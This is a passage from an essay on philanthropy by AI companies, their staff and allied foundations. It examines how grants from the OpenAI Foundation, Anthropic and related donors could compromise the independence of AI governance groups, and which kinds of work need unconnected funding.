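The crudest form of influence is direct control, where a company tells its grantee what to study or say. The new funders are close enough to the companies to attempt it. OpenAI's cofounder Wojciech Zaremba runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience team. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund and has not yet explained in detail how it will govern the fund. Anthropic's founders don't control its board alone. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects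 three of the seven directors, and a separate trust elects the other four.

Neither company is publicly known to have ordered a governance grantee to change its findings, but this is weak reassurance because most of the money has yet to arrive. A company can also exert influence by choosing the questions. In August 2026 OpenAI itself, not the foundation, funded 14 policy projects by independent organisations, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. It invited them to test, challenge and build on the ideas in its own policy paper, so the grantees can disagree with OpenAI but start from its proposals.

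Self-censorship is much harder to detect. A think tank that hopes for a grant may decide not to write a critical report without outsiders knowing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that by January 2026 nonprofits and foundations were raising concerns about the OpenAI Foundation's independence, but those concerns don't show that anyone has kept quiet. PICO California is a counterexample, since it took the foundation's money and said it would keep campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring. A researcher could compare what groups published about OpenAI and Anthropic before and after accepting their money, but no one seems to have done so.

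Free staff and software may create similar pressures. In *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, Varela asks whether offers such as Claude Corps are too good to be true. A civil rights group that relies on Claude would have more to lose by criticising Anthropic than a food bank would, since the food bank probably has little to say about AI law anyway.

The evidence is better for a shared outlook. Many people at Anthropic believe advanced AI is dangerous and that careful companies should build it anyway. A donor who thinks this will more readily fund model testing than a campaign to stop development, and doesn't need to pressure anyone. The donors and the existing funders also know each other. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, and the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its disease work. According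 to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, staff donations could flood nonprofits aligned with effective altruism.

One exception is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic whose funding priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient's advice. Thousands of employees making their own decisions could fund more varied work than one large foundation, although they all chose to work for the same company.

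### Safeguards, and the case for informed donors

Coefficient has tried to separate its grants from its investments. In October 2026 it said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. The charity says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The arrangement works because the charity that gains from a higher share price has no say in AI policy grants. A small conflict remains because Coefficient also wants the malaria charity to do well.

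Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports, citing a spokesperson, that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit. The transfer removes the personal gain, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares and funds causes they care about, they have a charitable interest in Anthropic's success.

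The Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule: it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its pool. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a funder can raise large sums without this money. Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention outside investors in AI companies, who have a similar financial interest.

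Refusing the money would exclude donors who understand AI well and may choose better grants. Berger says that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that early funders backed such work when most people found it strange. Foundation staff who lack confidence in judging AI proposals might well have missed it. This is a good reason to let informed donors pay for technical research, but not to let them choose who investigates their own companies, because expertise doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

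Priya Shanker argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that established foundations have spent decades dealing with competing groups and building coalitions. She contrasts this with Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million effort to reform schools in Newark, which struggled partly because it began without enough support from residents. Shanker concedes that established foundations make this mistake too. But an AI law that workers and patients helped shape will be easier to defend than one that seems to come from AI company shareholders.

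### Are established foundations independent?

Omidyar Network, a member of Humanity AI, bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying it wanted to help the company keep its ethical commitments. It also funds workers who want more control over AI and belongs to a coalition that aims to curb the influence of AI developers. If it still holds the shares, it gains financially when Anthropic, one of those developers, grows.

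The stated reason for buying the stake has been less convincing since Anthropic went public. Its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and can outvote all the other shareholders combined, so a small investor has to rely on persuasion. Omidyar Network's financial interest has meanwhile grown, because Anthropic was worth $183 billion before the fundraising talks that Fortune (2026) described in January and about eight times as much when it went public. Omidyar Network's record of funding labor groups suggests that the stake has not made it timid. It could remove most of the doubt by selling the shares, or by giving them to a charity that has nothing to do with AI, as Coefficient does.

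Partnerships also connect established foundations to AI money. The Rockefeller Foundation, which helped fund Timnit Gebru's institute, says it joined the OpenAI Foundation in October 2026 to launch a $50 million program for AI in city services. The program funds AI adoption and may do a lot of good, but a Rockefeller grantee that wanted to sue OpenAI would now have to wonder how its funder would react.

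Nearly every large endowment also owns some technology shares. Suppose 15% of MacArthur's $9.2 billion were in companies that depend heavily on AI. A law that cut the value of those shares by 10% would cost the endowment $138 million, or 1.5% of its value. At a 5% payout, it would then give about $7 million less in grants each year. A fund that held only Anthropic shares would lose the full 10%.

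So these holdings weaken established foundations' claim to independence only slightly, as long as they are diversified. Concentrated holdings can weaken it more. The Packard Foundation once kept most of its wealth in Hewlett-Packard and a company split off from it. When technology shares crashed after 2000, the foundation lost more than half its assets and had to cut its grants sharply. A foundation that funds AI governance should disclose any direct stake in an AI developer and keep the people who manage that stake out of grant decisions.

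### Which work needs unconnected money?

Work that could lower the value of AI companies' shares if it succeeded needs donors with no large stake in the industry. This includes lawsuits against the companies, campaigns for strict liability or for limits on development, and the work of watchdogs such as Encode and the Midas Project and of reporters who investigate the companies.

Independent testing needs some of the same protection. An auditor whose report could delay a model's release should get most of its income from people who don't own shares in the developer or its competitors. Much technical safety research needs less protection, because companies also benefit when their models behave as intended. AI money can also pay for training government experts and preparing for engineered pandemics, if the recipients disclose it.

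The work that most needs money unconnected to AI fortunes is also some of the cheapest. A group the size of Encode costs about $500,000 a year, so $20 million would support forty of them for a year. That is a fifth of what Humanity AI's members have promised to spend in an average year.
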